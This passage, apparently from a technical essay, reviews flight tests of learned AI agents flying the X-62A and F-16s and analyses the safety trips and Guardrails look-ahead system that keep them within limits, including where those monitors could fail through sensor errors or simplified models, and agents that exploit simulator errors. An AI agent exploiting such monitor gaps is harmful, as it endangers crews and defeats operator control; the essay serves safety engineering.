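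The limits also keep the aircraft where its aerodynamic model is likely to be accurate. For the typical fighter described in the first section, roll reversal at Mach 0.9 began above 16 degrees. The X-62A's limit is also 16 degrees. This is a coincidence, since the aircraft are different, but an agent held below that angle is much less likely to encounter such effects.

This reasoning holds only if the limits exclude dangerous combinations and the measurements are right. An angle of attack of 15 degrees may be safe by itself but not together with a large sideslip. If an angle-of-attack sensor reads 4 degrees too low, a limit set to trip at 16 degrees will not trip until the true angle is 20.

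The system does not guard against collisions, because the variables that Hobbs and colleagues list describe the aircraft's own motion and not its distance from the ground or from another aircraft. The team plans separate collision protection, sets minimum and maximum altitudes, and relies on the safety pilot as the last defence.

Simulation is still useful, because an agent that trips the system every twenty seconds wastes expensive flights. But if simulation wrongly predicts that an agent will stay within the limits, the usual result is an interrupted test.

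### Air Combat Evolution, 2022 and 2023

Learned agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme and one of its own. Both programmes' agents faced simulated opponents, the laboratory's at long range and DARPA's in practice dogfights. DARPA had planned to fly its agents on small-scale aircraft first but skipped that stage, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The safety trips probably made skipping it easier to accept.

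The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's account does not describe the differences or their size. A slightly wider turn and a slow oscillation would both fit Hefron's description, but would have very different implications for loss of control.

In September 2023 the agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. A safety pilot can do very little in that time, so the gradual build-up mattered more for preventing a collision than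 the ability to disengage.

The programme made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, and Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reports that they never had to take over from the AI. Neither gives the number of automatic trips across the whole programme, which would be a better measure of how often the agents approached a limit.

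The record is encouraging but short. Several organisations supplied agents, and engineers often changed the software overnight, so no single version flew all 21 flights. Even if the flights had been 21 independent tests of one agent without a loss of control, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13 percent per flight. The flights also took place inside limits designed to prevent a loss of control, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would behave without those limits.

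### Have Remy, 2025

A later project, Have Remy, tested whether agents trained in simple, randomised simulations could fly the real aircraft. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America describes the selection:

1. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and tested them in simplified simulations.
2. The best agents moved on to a medium-fidelity simulation and then to a high-fidelity one.
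3. Students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres planned for the real aircraft.
4. At least five agents flew the X-62A, in about six flights during the autumn of 2025.

In flight, the crew chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, then handed control to the agent. The agent flew until it evaded a simulated missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over.

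Selecting agents in stages saves flight time, but like training, it favours agents that benefit from errors in the simulators. If all three simulations used the same aerodynamic data, an agent that relied on a mistake in those data could have passed every stage.

The agents mostly flew manoeuvres the crews recognised, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that one agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew in their seats before the turn became a dive.

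In a bank of 60 degrees to the right, a load factor of −1 g accelerates the aircraft to the left at 0.87 g. The wing's force also points partly downwards and adds to gravity, giving a downward acceleration of 1.5 g. These figures are illustrative, as the actual ones are not public. This diving turn could be a sensible way to avoid a missile, but fighter pilots rarely fly it because negative g is so unpleasant.

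An unfamiliar manoeuvre can also stay within the range of the aircraft's aerodynamic data. At 150 metres per second near sea level, an F-16 needs a wing angle only about 3 degrees below the angle of zero lift to produce −1 g, and the tables of the textbook F-16 model extend to −10 degrees. The manoeuvre that surprised the crew may therefore have been predictable in simulation, but Aerospace America does not report whether the same agent had flown it there. A team can check by replaying the recorded scenario in the simulator. If the simulated agent also banks right and pushes, the simulator's prediction was correct and the crew had not seen it. If the agent banks left and pulls, something in the simulated aircraft or its sensors is wrong.

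The Aviationist cites a Lockheed Martin statement that the students flew more than 100 test points and that the agents transferred well from simulation to flight. The project also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's performance in the air matches its performance in simulation. A build-up needs this comparison, and publishing the results would make the claim of good transfer much easier to judge. For now, the evidence is the participants' unanimous opinion that the transfer worked.

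### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s, 2026

In Air Combat Evolution, the agent received its opponent's position as data rather than finding it with a sensor. In April 2026, agents instead used an infrared sensor pod to find and intercept real aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, and Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, identifies the target as a T-38 jet trainer.

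The infrared pod adds another source of bad inputs. A wrong estimate of the target's position could cause a strange command on the X-62A, as it probably did on the small interception drone described earlier. The safety trips would still work, because they respond to the aircraft's own motion and do not depend on the pod.

A parallel programme that month tested an agent from an outside supplier, together with improved safety rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by the operator. Engineers finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*).

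The Air Force has also begun to fly agents on F-16s from its ordinary fleet, in a programme called VENOM. The team again worked in stages. Pilots flew the modified aircraft themselves in June 2026 to check that everything worked with the new equipment, and an agent first took control about a month later (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*).

DARPA (2026) states that the added equipment leaves the F-16's core software unchanged and that a pilot can switch between human and AI control. This suggests that the agent's commands pass through the standard control law. If so, the F-16's built-in limiters restrain the agent as they restrain a pilot. DARPA does not mention an equivalent of the X-62A's 200 automatic limits. If there is none, a VENOM test relies more than an X-62A test on the pilot's reactions and on simulation-based predictions about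 the agent.

### Guardrails: looking ahead before a limit

A safety trip ends the test point, which is a nuisance when the aim is to fly close to a limit. A system that corrects the command just enough to keep the aircraft within the limit would let the test continue. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues flew such a system on the X-62A in September 2024 and describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

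Guardrails constantly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. In these tests, the manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. If the simulated aircraft can complete the turn without breaking a limit, the present state is safe. The set of safe states is

$$S = \{x : h_I(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad h_I(x) = \min\Bigl\{h_b\bigl(\varphi_b(T,x)\bigr),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h\bigl(\varphi_b(\theta,x)\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

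Here $x$ is the present state, and $\varphi_b(\theta,x)$ is the state predicted after $\theta$ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function $h$ measures the margin to the nearest limit and becomes negative when the aircraft breaks that limit. The function $h_b$ is positive or zero if the manoeuvre is complete at the end of the look-ahead time $T$. $h_I$ is the smallest margin along the simulated manoeuvre.

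The look-ahead can be long. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, a level 180-degree turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres and takes 37 seconds.

Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command $u_{\text{pilot}}$ with the backup command $u_{\text{backup}}$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how close to the limit the system begins to intervene. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre of height, the pilot pushes for 0.5 g near an altitude floor, and the backup manoeuvre requires 2 g. With a margin of 150 metres, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the command is 0.57 g, almost what the pilot wanted. At 50 metres the command is 1.05 g, and at 10 metres it is 1.73 g.

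Singletary and colleagues flew 14 test points in five flights. The limits covered load factor, altitude and a geofence, a map boundary the aircraft must not cross. A human pilot flew every point and tried to break the limits. The system that enforces the limits is also meant to supervise AI, but these flights did not test it with a learned agent, which might push against the limits in ways a pilot would not.

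The aircraft did not cross the geofence or the altitude limits, even when the pilot pushed towards them for long periods, but it exceeded the load-factor limits by fractions of a g. Near the altitude limits it bobbed gently. As the system pushed the aircraft away from the limit, the margin grew, the pilot's command regained influence, and the aircraft approached the limit again. A stronger intervention would reduce this motion but leave the pilot less control.

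### When the look-ahead is wrong

Guardrails' look-ahead uses a much simplified model of the aircraft that cannot represent a stall, spin or departure. It treats the aircraft as a single point with no angle of attack or sideslip. Roll rate and load factor approach the commanded values smoothly, and the model leaves out changes in airspeed.

The small load-factor errors came from this simplification. Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, which would have been enough if the load factor had approached its target without overshooting, but a real aircraft often overshoots slightly. If it responded like a spring with a damping ratio of 0.7, a commanded step from 1 to 4 g would peak at about 4.14 g. Setting the cap a little below the true limit would solve the problem.

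Larger errors are harder to absorb. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second towards an altitude floor, and its backup manoeuvre is a 3 g pull-up. The look-ahead assumes that the load factor builds up with a time constant of 0.3 seconds.

| Real aircraft | Height needed to stop the descent | Distance below the floor |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 78 m | 0 m |
| Time constant of 0.8 seconds | 97 m | 20 m |
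| 20 percent slower, so only 1.9 g available | 153 m | 75 m |

The last column assumes that the pull-up starts at the latest moment that is safe according to the model. The third row is the most worrying, because lift falls with the square of the airspeed and the look-ahead does not model speed. The omission was noticeable in flight. Singletary and colleagues mention rapid losses of speed in some tests and suggest adding limits on angle of attack and pitch angle.

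Guardrails corrects some errors because it restarts the look-ahead from the measured state many times during a manoeuvre. If the aircraft sinks faster than predicted, the margin shrinks and the backup command gains weight sooner. But this helps only while the aircraft has control in reserve, and an aircraft already pulling as hard as it can has none. Designers can keep a reserve by planning the backup manoeuvre with less than full performance, such as a 2 g pull-up when 3 g is available, but the system must then intervene earlier.

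Singletary and colleagues argue that simplified models are good enough, citing theory and experience with drones and walking robots. Their results support this for altitude limits and geofences in normal flight. But the argument requires an aircraft that follows its commanded roll rate and load factor fairly closely, which it no longer does in a departure. If the effect of the ailerons reversed, the backup turn would roll the aircraft the wrong way while the look-ahead still predicted a safe escape.

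This is a good reason to keep the safety trips as a backup to the look-ahead system. Hobbs and colleagues likewise place their look-ahead system inside the trip limits. A trip set at 16 degrees activates when the measured angle reaches 16 degrees, whatever the look-ahead system predicts.

### Departures that never happen

The disengagement that makes these flights safe also removes the evidence needed to check a predicted departure. Suppose that a trip occurs at 16 degrees angle of attack:

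| Simulation without trips | Real aircraft without trips | What the flight records |
|---|---|---|
| Departs at 25° | Would depart | A trip at 16° |
| Departs at 25° | Would recover | A trip at 16° |
| Reaches 25° and recovers | Would depart | A trip at 16° |

The first prediction is right, the second is a false alarm and the third is a missed danger, but all three flights end the same way, so flying more of them would not help tell these cases apart.

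The team can still test the simulation's predictions up to the trip by comparing them with flight data on how fast the angle of attack was rising, how far the surfaces had moved and how often trips occurred. If simulation predicts trips in 6 percent of test points and 15 occur in 100 independent points, chance alone would produce a result that high only about once in a thousand such series. The team would then know that something in the simulation was wrong, without having endangered the aircraft.

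No public account appears to compare a predicted departure of a learned agent on the X-62A with what happened in flight. DARPA reported differences from simulation and Lockheed Martin reported good transfer, but both were describing flight inside the limits, and neither published figures. Confirming a predicted departure would require letting the aircraft lose control, which is better done with a drop model or a small remotely piloted jet than with a unique F-16 carrying two people.
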